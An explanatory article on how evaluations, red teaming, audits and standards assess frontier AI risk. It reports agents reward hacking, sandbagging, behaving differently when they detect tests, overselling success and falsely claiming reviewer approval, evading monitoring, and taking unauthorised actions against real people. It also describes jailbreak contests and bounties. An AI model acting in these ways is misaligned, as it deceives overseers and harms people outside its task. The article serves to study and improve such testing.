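# Evaluations, red teaming, interpretability, standards and auditing as combined tools for managing AI risk and keeping its benefits

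## The five tools and the questions they answer

Evaluations, red teaming, interpretability, standards and auditing are the main ways developers, governments and outside researchers try to establish whether an advanced AI system is safe enough to build and use. All five have only recently been applied to AI, though auditing has long been used in finance and red teaming comes from security work. The debate about them centres on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model or system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

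### Frontier models and what can go wrong

A frontier model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Developers set the weights in two stages. During pretraining, a program adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts a vast body of text and other data well. During post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses and train it to refuse certain requests. Staff then test the model, often with invited outsiders. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024), a think tank's submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Customers usually reach a released model through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay on the company's servers,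 though some developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

Most of the discussion concerns four dangers. People may misuse a model, for instance to carry out a cyberattack. A model may behave in ways nobody intended, from giving faulty medical advice to pursuing the wrong goal. In the extreme case, called loss of control, a model escapes human oversight, perhaps by deceiving its overseers. Finally, a thief may copy a model's weights and use them without the developer's filters and monitoring. Brundage and colleagues add social effects such as addiction to AI, and they warn that even a model a company uses only in-house can cause harm.

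### One claim, five questions

The differences between the tools are easiest to see when they are applied to a single claim. Suppose a developer announces that its new model will not help a novice make a biological weapon. This could be true because the model lacks the knowledge, because it has the knowledge but refuses to give it out, or because a filter outside the model catches the answer. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) distinguished between a model's capability and its safeguards. It defined a class of risky models partly by whether they substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, acquire or use such weapons, and the definition covered a capable model even if the developer shipped it with safeguards such as refusal training or filters.

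An evaluator asks how the model performs under set conditions. For the weapon claim, that roughly means putting a fixed list of questions about pathogens to the model and counting the correct answers and the refusals. Correct answers indicate capability and refusals indicate propensity, a distinction used by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is how likely it is to do it across different settings. A model that can lay out every step but nearly always refuses has high capability and low propensity. It is more worrying than a model with low capability and high propensity, which readily produces useless recipes, because somebody may find a way round the capable model's refusals.

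Red teamers look for that way round by asking whether anyone can make the model fail. For the weapon claim, they would play the novice, rewording refused questions or splitting the project into innocent-looking pieces until the model helps. A single success shows that the failure is possible but, as Apollo Research points out, not how often it would occur in ordinary use. An unsuccessful search shows very little, since the team may have missed a method that works.

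Measuring whether a model "helps" a novice also requires a comparison, because a novice can already search the internet. RAND, a US research institute, included such a comparison in an exercise that Ee and colleagues recommend as a model. Fourteen teams, each with three researchers, planned biological attacks. Some teams had the internet and one of two language models, while the rest had only the internet. Eight experts in biology and security then judged the plans. The internet-only teams were needed to tell whether the AI had improved the plans. However, the experts judged only written plans, not whether the teams could build a working weapon.

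Both kinds of test can treat the model as a black box, with the tester seeing only its inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activity inside the model as it runs. Interpretability researchers use this access to study what is happening inside the model. For the weapon claim, they would look for dangerous knowledge that does not appear in the model's answers. This is useful because black-box tests are poor at proving that such knowledge is absent. A model that fails the pathogen questions may be ignorant, or the evaluator may have asked badly. Apollo Research told NIST that real confidence in an absence would take stronger methods, such as interpretability, but acknowledged that those methods still had to improve. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, uses "white box" more loosely in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), applying it to audits with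 substantial access to a company's processes as well as its models.

Once the evaluator, the red team and the interpretability researchers have reported, somebody still has to decide what counts as good enough. That is the purpose of a standard, which is a written, agreed statement of what to measure, how to measure it or what result is acceptable. For the weapon claim, a standard would define who counts as a novice and how far the model's users may outperform the internet-only group before the developer has to act. The 2023 order left this open, since its definition put no figure on "substantially". *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights group in Washington, recommends that evaluators set their threshold for concern before they run the test, presumably because a developer who sees the score first can set the threshold just beyond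 it.

Finally, an auditor asks whether the developer's claims are true. In the definition Brundage and colleagues give, outsiders with deep access to a developer's confidential information rigorously check what it says about safety and security, and also judge how well its systems and practices meet the standards that apply to them. They also grade audits by how much confidence each kind can support. To check the weapon claim, an auditor would find out whether the model the company tested is the one it sells, whether the filter is switched on, and whether staff left bad results out of the published summary.

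Evaluation, verification and assessment are easy to confuse. Evaluation produces a measurement, verification checks a claim someone has already made, and assessment is the wider judgement of how much risk remains. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests. An evaluator produced that figure, and a verifier can rerun the test to check it. An assessor may still judge the risk to be high, because the other 2 percent could include the one answer an attacker needs. Brundage and colleagues warn of a related mistake, the "abstraction error" of testing one component in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the risk from the whole system or company. For example, an accurate refusal rate doesn't show whether someone could steal the model's weights.

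### Why the words run together

In practice, Bogen found, practitioners and policymakers often use auditing, impact assessment, red teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably. (Assurance is justified confidence in a safety claim, for people who cannot check it themselves.) Her clearest example is red teaming, which organisers use for different purposes. Some want to discover harms that nobody has foreseen, which calls for a large, varied group of testers who are free to try anything. Others want to know whether a particular safeguard holds, and they are better off with specialists and a fixed protocol. Red teaming also varies in scale. Ee and colleagues apply the term both to a 2023 public event, where about 2,200 people had 50 minutes each to make chatbots misbehave, and to simulations of a determined attacker that can run for weeks or months.

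Some of the confusion comes from the history of the terms. Gruetzemacher (2024), in *NIST AI EO RFI Comments*, traces the school of "evals", short for evaluations, to the cybersecurity community, where it was already bundled with red teaming. The 2023 executive order then broadened the meaning of "red teaming". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed that security specialists use the term for imitating an attacker, while the order's definition covers any structured testing for flaws, adversarial or not.

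Specialists also disagree about which term includes the others. Apollo Research treats red teaming as a type of evaluation, and evaluation as one part of auditing. NTIA, which has contributed to the same American policy debate, lists both audits and red teaming as types of independent evaluation. Either scheme is workable on its own, but the choice between them would affect what a law requires. Under Apollo Research's definitions, a law that required "an evaluation" would demand far less than one that required "an audit". If the law used NTIA's definitions instead, an audit would be one way to meet a requirement for an evaluation.

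This matters because the words carry prestige. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk given a few months after the survey, Bogen (2025) recalled that everybody wanted an audit, and that one of the first questions her group was asked was what an audit is. She feared box-ticking, where a company can say it does red teaming and lawmakers can say they required it, but nobody has looked for the risk that matters.

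She avoids this problem by ignoring the label and asking about an exercise's scope and independence. Scope ranges from open-ended exploration to the measurement of a single number. Independence depends on how far the company under examination controls the questions and the publication of the answers. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools. The audits compare each group's selection rate with that of the group the tool selects most often. They are narrow in scope and fairly independent. Their figures can be compared across companies, but they are badly suited to spotting discrimination that this comparison does not capture. A developer's own exploratory red teaming before launch has a wide scope and little independence. It can catch surprises while there is still time to fix them, but outsiders must rely on the company's account of what it found.

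### How US policy grouped the tools

People often name these practices together in good part because of the 2023 order, which Biden signed on October 30. Section 4.1 covered four of the five tools. It gave NIST 270 days to work towards industry standards for safe AI, to begin producing guidance and benchmarks for "evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", and to write guidelines for red teaming. Another section required companies developing the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. Until NIST had written its guidance, those reports had to include the results of any tests the company had run on whether its model made it easier for non-state actors to develop or acquire biological weapons, which is close to the weapon claim above.

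Section 4.1 does not mention interpretability, and neither does the request for information that NIST (2023) published in December 2023, with public comments due by February 2, 2024. But NIST did ask about the limitations of red teaming, which additional practices could fill the gaps, and how red teaming could complement other techniques. Apollo Research replied that evaluators should pair benchmarks with red teaming, and add interpretability methods as these matured, to investigate the causes of a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Ee and colleagues urged developers to build several layers of defence that fail for unrelated reasons. Four of the five tools therefore came from the White House, and the fifth came from researchers who thought the other four did not reveal enough about the inside of the model.

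NIST published a draft guide to managing misuse risk on July 26, 2024, the last of the 270 days the order allowed. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. In June 2026 he signed a new one, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as continuing a shift from AI safety towards security. The new order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, and it calls for a classified process to measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Participation is voluntary. Testing therefore remains part of federal policy, but with a narrower purpose than it had in 2023.

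### The argument in two parts

The case for the five tools makes two claims. The first is that the tools complement each other, so together they provide more useful evidence than any one of them could alone. Bogen concludes that no single method or degree of independence can meet all the goals people have for testing AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review to which more than 100 experts contributed, takes the same view, and according to IISD it recommends layering several approaches.

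Combining tools helps only if they do not all fail together, and there is already some reason to think they might. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, AAP's announcement of the review, notes that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a model could mislead both evaluators and red teams, and an auditor who relied on their results would repeat the error. Anyone who argues for combining the tools has to show that at least one would catch what the others miss.

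The other claim is that society can use these tools and still gain AI's benefits. The 2023 order promised to address risks "without unduly reducing its benefits". Others go further and argue that the benefits require checking AI systems. Apollo Research argues that AI's social and economic benefits depend on a level of risk that citizens will accept, and Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to make investors and high-stakes industries more willing to rely on frontier AI. NTIA made a similar argument, citing testimony to Congress that brakes let people drive faster. These are predictions about how customers and investors will behave, and Apollo Research, as an evaluations company, stands to gain if people believe them.

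Critics dispute this claim for opposite reasons. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, objected to NIST's draft guide because it advises developers to stop work on a model that displays significant misuse risk. It argued that much of America's industrial base would never have existed if earlier inventors had faced such caution. Other critics think the tools are far too weak to manage the risks, and want developers to slow down or stop, at least until better ones exist.

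## How evaluations measure what a model can do and tends to do

An evaluation usually produces a percentage, which is easy to publish and compare. The meaning of that percentage depends on choices the evaluator made before testing the model.

### From a threat to a decision

Evaluators start with a threat model, which sets out who might cause harm, how they would do it, and which part of the job an AI system could make easier. The threat has to be specific enough to test, such as a person with no laboratory training using a chatbot to learn the techniques for producing a virus, rather than "biological weapons" in general. A threat this narrow leaves out many others. A model that is little use to a novice may be very useful to a trained virologist, so a developer worried about both needs two evaluations.

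The evaluator then picks tasks to stand in for the threat, since no responsible tester would have people build a weapon. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or jobs with a scoring rule. An evaluator can rerun it on each new model, and it costs far less than a laboratory study with human participants.

The next step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability. An evaluator might rewrite the instructions, let the model run code, allow it ten attempts, or train it further on similar problems. The evaluator also has to remove the safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply for the more permissive Mythos. An evaluator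 who put dangerous biology questions to Fable would mostly be testing its safeguards rather than the underlying model's ability.

Evaluators then have to score the results. This is trivial for multiple-choice questions but much harder for agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks by themselves, because an agent can reach the right answer by cheating.

Finally, the evaluator compares the score with a threshold, ideally one fixed in advance, and the developer decides whether to release the model, add safeguards, restrict access or stop. A sensible developer sets the threshold somewhat below the level it considers dangerous, because tests miss some of a model's ability and users will find better prompts and build better tools after the release.

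### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do, provided the model solved the problems fairly. A model may fail a problem because it lacks the ability, but also because of a clumsy prompt, a missing tool, too little time, a refusal, or deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks when an evaluator only pastes in the questions, and 65 when another team gives it a code interpreter and ten attempts at each task. Neither team made a mistake. The model can solve at least 65 of the tasks, and a third team might get it to solve 80.

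This is awkward for safety, because a developer who wants to release a model needs the opposite evidence, that the model *can't* do something dangerous. As a substitute, evaluators usually keep improving the elicitation until more effort stops raising the score. That makes a large hidden ability less likely, but it doesn't rule out a technique that nobody has thought of yet, and attackers have much longer to look for one than the evaluators did.

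The lower bound holds only if the successes were genuine. NIST staff who reviewed old test records describe "solution contamination", in which an agent obtains information that the evaluator did not mean it to have and that would not be available in the real setting. An agent that looks up the answer gets credit for an ability it may not have. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, but warned that its search tool could have missed some. A published capability score can therefore be too low because of weak elicitation or too high because of cheating, and readers need to know how hard the evaluator worked to avoid both problems.

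### Testing people with and without AI

Even a perfect capability score measures only the model, while the threat involves a person using it. An uplift trial measures the difference AI makes to people's work. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, give everyone the same task, and compare the results. RAND's exercise with teams of planners made this kind of comparison, but the teams only produced written plans.

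In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) applied the idea in a working laboratory. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The volunteers worked without instructors or written protocols on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, over 39 four-hour sessions in eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

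The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6 percent).

The trial produced only nine successes, too few to show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the main measure, their 95 percent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

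Other measures suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

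The trial also shows why elicitation matters. Every volunteer had four hours of training in using language models, yet 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences or reagents, errors that are hard for a novice to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial is realistic if the threat is an untrained person struggling to use a chatbot, but it probably understates the danger from a novice who is skilled at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

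Uplift trials are the best evidence available on whether a model helps people, but they are slow. The newest models in this trial came out in August 2025, and the paper appeared six months later, so the trial provides no direct evidence about the models on sale at the end of 2026.

### What a model tends to do

Two models can be equally capable of a behavior but differ in their propensity for it, and a capability test would not show that difference. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the open-source research group EleutherAI, describes two small models trained on examples of "reward hacking", which means cheating on a task in a way that passes the automatic check. When asked to look for new ways to cheat, both models found about 35 percent of them. When not asked, one model still cheated in about 25 percent of cases and the other in under 5 percent.

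A propensity test is meant to show what a model does with an ordinary request, so the evaluator has to avoid heavy prompting. The largest public comparison of this kind is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

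Scores for the 20 models varied enormously:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too big to be chance, but the order near the top is much less certain. A model that cheated in one of five repeats of a single scenario, and nowhere else, would score 0.8 percent. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its score of 4.1 percent is rough. Gray Swan funds these public tests itself, under written rules on conflicts of interest, but the customers for its private evaluations include AI developers.

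Other benchmarks produce quite different numbers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 somewhat older models from four developers and reported cheating rates from 0 to 13.9 percent. The numbers differ partly because the models are different, but also because the tasks are, and a model that never cheats on one set of tasks may cheat on another. A statement that a model cheats 4 percent of the time therefore refers to its rate on a particular set of tasks.

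Scoring is another source of error. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions and flag any step that broke the rules, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This monitor misses some cases, so AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models AISI tested cheated at least once. It also reports that the models described this as wrong less than half the time when questioned later, so asking the model is a poor way to check.

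*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks: extra tests hidden from the agent, a language model acting as judge, and an alert for any change to the test files. The judge did very well in clear-cut cases, and the hidden tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by planting detectable shortcuts in each task. A program can then reliably record when an agent takes one, but the count covers only the planted shortcuts.

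Companies increasingly run agents in teams, but a propensity measured on one agent at a time may be a very poor guide to the same model's behaviour in a group. Better scoring won't fix this. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that cheating spreads between agents. Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid let some agents see a teammate's cheat in a shared record of submissions. Among those who saw a cheat that had passed, 94 percent cheated too, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. Labelling the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

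Evaluators can avoid artificial tasks by studying real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched 8,600 real coding sessions for two kinds of severe misbehaviour, overselling success and evading monitoring, and found each in around 2 percent of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Because nobody staged these sessions, the figures are more convincing than most. But this kind of evidence is available only after people have started using the model, so it is a dangerous way to find out whether the model can help someone make biological weapons.

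### How much a clean test proves about rare failures

A failure that occurs in 2 percent of sessions is fairly easy to find, although a test of 50 sessions would still miss it more than a third of the time. Much rarer failures also matter when a model has many users, and testers can rarely run enough trials to rule them out.

Take an evaluator who runs 300 trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1 percent, that comes to 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. Any higher rate would make such a lucky run even less likely. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. (A handy approximation, the "rule of three", is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

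One percent sounds small. If people use the model a million times a day, it means about 10,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but 300 clean trials cannot exclude 10,000. The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of trials:

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
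| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume, among other things, that the trials are independent and that the scorer catches every failure. If the 300 prompts are really 10 prompts with 30 rewordings each, and the rewordings all succeed or fail together, the evaluator effectively has 10 trials and the bound rises to about 26 percent. If the trials are independent but the scorer catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles from 1 percent to 2 percent.

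The calculation also treats the trials as a random sample of real use, which is the hardest assumption to defend. Real users write in other languages, paste in strange documents and carry on conversations for hours. Some are attackers, who do not choose prompts at random. An attacker who finds the one prompt in a million that works can use it every time, which makes the average failure rate almost irrelevant.

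Repeated trials are still useful. An upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate may be adequate for a chatbot that occasionally gets a recipe wrong. For a failure that could kill thousands of people, no practical number of ordinary trials is enough, and a developer needs some other reason to believe the model is safe, such as evidence that it lacks the ability to cause that failure.

### Thresholds and sudden jumps

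Anthropic relied on evidence of that kind in November 2026 when it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of the company's two biology thresholds, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the company's published test results, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but has doubts about the method.

In the exercise he quotes, people used the model on difficult scientific problems, one on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare earths. Graders marked their reports and estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

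The time saved had risen sharply but feasibility was still poor, and it was unclear which should decide the matter. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and says that such judgements are ultimately a matter of "vibes". This criticism is fair, because people outside the company can't check whether a model has crossed a threshold if they don't know where it is.

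Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but people are unreliable judges of what they would have done without help. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, volunteers without AI became steadily more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. A comparison group without the model would provide stronger evidence than these self-reports.

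Mowshowitz's larger worry is that scores rise with each model in steps that look small, and then one day somebody works out how to get past the remaining weaknesses. He is not convinced that anyone would see this coming from these tests, though he thinks it unlikely that this model has reached that point.

An evaluator who looks only at finished projects can see almost no progress for a long time and then a leap, even if the model is improving steadily at each step. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any of them fails. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the project about once in 1,000 attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 90 percent, it will complete the project in about 35 attempts out of 100. Real steps are rarely independent or equally hard, but the pattern is common enough to plan for. One remedy is to score the intermediate steps, as Hong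 and colleagues did.

Scores sometimes leap from one model to the next. AISI's most demanding cyber range, a simulated corporate network with strong defences, has 12 tests. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12.

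The range is now saturated, meaning that the best models get full marks and it can no longer separate them from stronger successors. Only a few model versions earlier, every model scored zero, so the range gave no warning of progress. AISI will need a harder range, and evaluators in every field have to keep replacing their tests for the same reason. A saturated test still shows that the ability exists, and for a dangerous ability that may be all a developer needs to know before acting.

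### Unrealistic tests and models that notice them

Small details of a test can affect the results more than the choice of model does. For the RealityTest benchmark, AISI had people write questions that a user might ask to find out whether they were talking to a machine, then put those questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models in realistic settings. Among the text models, the share of answers disclosing that the model was a machine ranged from 8 to 92 percent. The wording of the question accounted for 26 to 37 percent of the variation in responses, and the choice of model for 10 to 18 percent. Testing with a few neat, computer-written questions would have produced a misleading ranking of the models.

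Another drawback of unrealistic tests is that a model may recognise them. This recognition, known as evaluation awareness, can undermine both capability and propensity tests. A model might hide a dangerous skill or behave unusually well during what appears to be a test.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws attention to a figure in the same Anthropic results. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, the company found signs in 43 percent of its behavioural test transcripts that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed. That is the number a reader needs. A model that spots every test and behaves the same anyway would be no problem,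 whereas one that spots a few tests and cleans up its act in exactly those would be a serious one.

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a study of a closely related effect. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour depends on who appears to be asking. This matters in practice because some coding tools automatically show the model the user's email address. The researchers created 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They gave Claude models the same four kinds of task under each identity: predicting their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimating their chances on hard questions, grading answers, and responding to borderline requests.

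The differences were small on average. When the user appeared to be a famous AI figure, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 1.4 percentage points, and its grades fell by about a tenth of a point out of ten. It refused requests about as often as before. But the shifts were much larger for certain people. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious.

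The effect extends beyond Anthropic's models. Zhong and colleagues tested Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Reported confidence was lower than with ordinary users in 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. In a full run on GLM-5.2, another company's model, safety researchers' identities again produced most of the largest shifts, but a different person ranked first and Askell ranked 45th.

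Zhong and colleagues say that the behaviour is not obviously harmful in the situations they tried, but it raises a problem for testing. Many evaluations use invented names and companies, so they would miss any behaviour that a model reserves for particular people. Evaluators who test under their own names may see behaviour that most users would not, because safety researchers are far from typical users.

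This is also getting harder to notice. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators search it for mentions of being tested or of who the user is. The user's identity came up in 30 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning traces and 64 percent of those from the older GLM-4.6. The figure is below 3 percent for the newest GPT and Claude models, although their behaviour still shifts. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception, at 63 percent. Finding no mention of a test in a model's reasoning is therefore no longer much reassurance.

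Designers can respond by making tests more realistic, with real software, plausible users and perhaps an internet connection, but they then have to put more effort into containment. A model can mistake real systems for part of the exercise and do damage. In 2026, models under test reached real outside systems on several occasions. In UK government safety tests, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, as Muncaster reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) and Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

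## How red teaming searches for failures

Most of the evaluations described so far use a sample of tasks to estimate how often a model fails on the requests people are likely to make. Red teamers look for the worst failure they can cause, using any request an attacker could make.

Suppose one model gives a mildly unsafe answer to one request in 1,000. A second model gives unsafe answers only when the user adds a particular odd phrase, but then it will help with anything. The second model would score better on almost any random sample of requests, because the sample is very unlikely to include the phrase. Yet it is much more dangerous once somebody finds the phrase. A skilled red teamer has a better chance of finding it than random sampling does, because they use each answer to decide what to try next. For example, they might follow up on a hesitant refusal or a partial answer.

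However, nobody can put error bars on a red team's result. An evaluator can put them on an average from a random sample, because the requests left out should resemble the ones included. The worst request may be unlike any that people have tried, so the worst failure a red team finds is only a lower bound on how bad the worst existing failure is.

### Running an exercise

A red team needs a threat model that describes the attacker in specific terms, including their skill, their time, and whether they can reach only the public app or also the weights. The organiser also has to define success. The usual target is a jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) defined success in a way that left little room for dispute. To win, an entrant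 had to find one prompt that made the model answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering the company's moderation system.

The organiser and the team then agree on rules of engagement: which systems the team may attack, how to handle dangerous material, and who can stop the exercise. These rules matter even more when AI agents carry out the attacks. The agents that acted against real people during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had internet access because AISI wanted them to have a real attacker's tools. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. It tightened internet access, started monitoring runs as they happened and reassessed its test designs before resuming most of the work around the start of October, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

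When someone reports getting past a model's safeguards, the developer has to check whether the model produced the output and whether the output would help anyone do harm. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that, according to Anthropic, some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic's reply addressed both questions, though the company was not a neutral judge.

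The next step is to decide how serious the flaw is. The industry has no agreed scale for this, so Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a software vulnerability, just before it became public in December 2021. That jailbreak would have been severe then, but would rate 0 today because every security scanner already detects the vulnerability.

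Finally, the developer repairs the flaw and tests again. Developers also keep old attacks and rerun them on each new model, a practice called regression testing. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company did this before releasing GPT-6 Astra and also ran a new round of attacks with its latest internal red-teaming systems. New attacks are needed because a model can learn to resist the old ones without becoming much harder to attack in other ways.

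### Experts, machines, crowds and bounties

Domain experts are the most expensive red teamers per hour, but they are hard to replace for dangerous subjects. A virologist, unlike most jailbreak specialists, can tell whether an answer would work in a laboratory. Some of the most useful experts work for governments. Testers from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's standard detection methods. However, a handful of experts can explore only a few ideas in depth in a few weeks.

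Automated attackers are AI models that write attacks, read the replies and try again. Each attempt is cheap, and a developer can run them against every new version. But an automated attacker tends to repeat the tricks it knows, and a model trained against it gets good at resisting exactly those tricks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The company generated half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacker that it had kept out of training. It had also built the prompts to beat its earlier models, so those models' low scores on the same test are weak evidence of how much Astra has improved.

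Public competitions add variety to red teaming. Anthropic held one in February 2025 with eight levels, and at each level participants had to get the model to answer a question related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a week, 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a single universal jailbreak. The prize money was about 18 cents per exchange, far cheaper than expert time, although that excludes the cost of running the event. Although many people took part, they all worked on the same eight questions.

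Bug bounties are standing offers of payment for finding flaws, an idea borrowed from software security. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants have to apply for a place and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also runs a continuing programme, partly to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks, and it has offered bounties on safeguards it had not yet deployed, when flaws are easiest to fix. If nobody succeeds, the developer pays little in rewards but doesn't know whether the safeguard is strong or the best attackers were working on something else. Bounties also won't attract people who plan to use the flaws they find.

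### What 1,000 attempts can do

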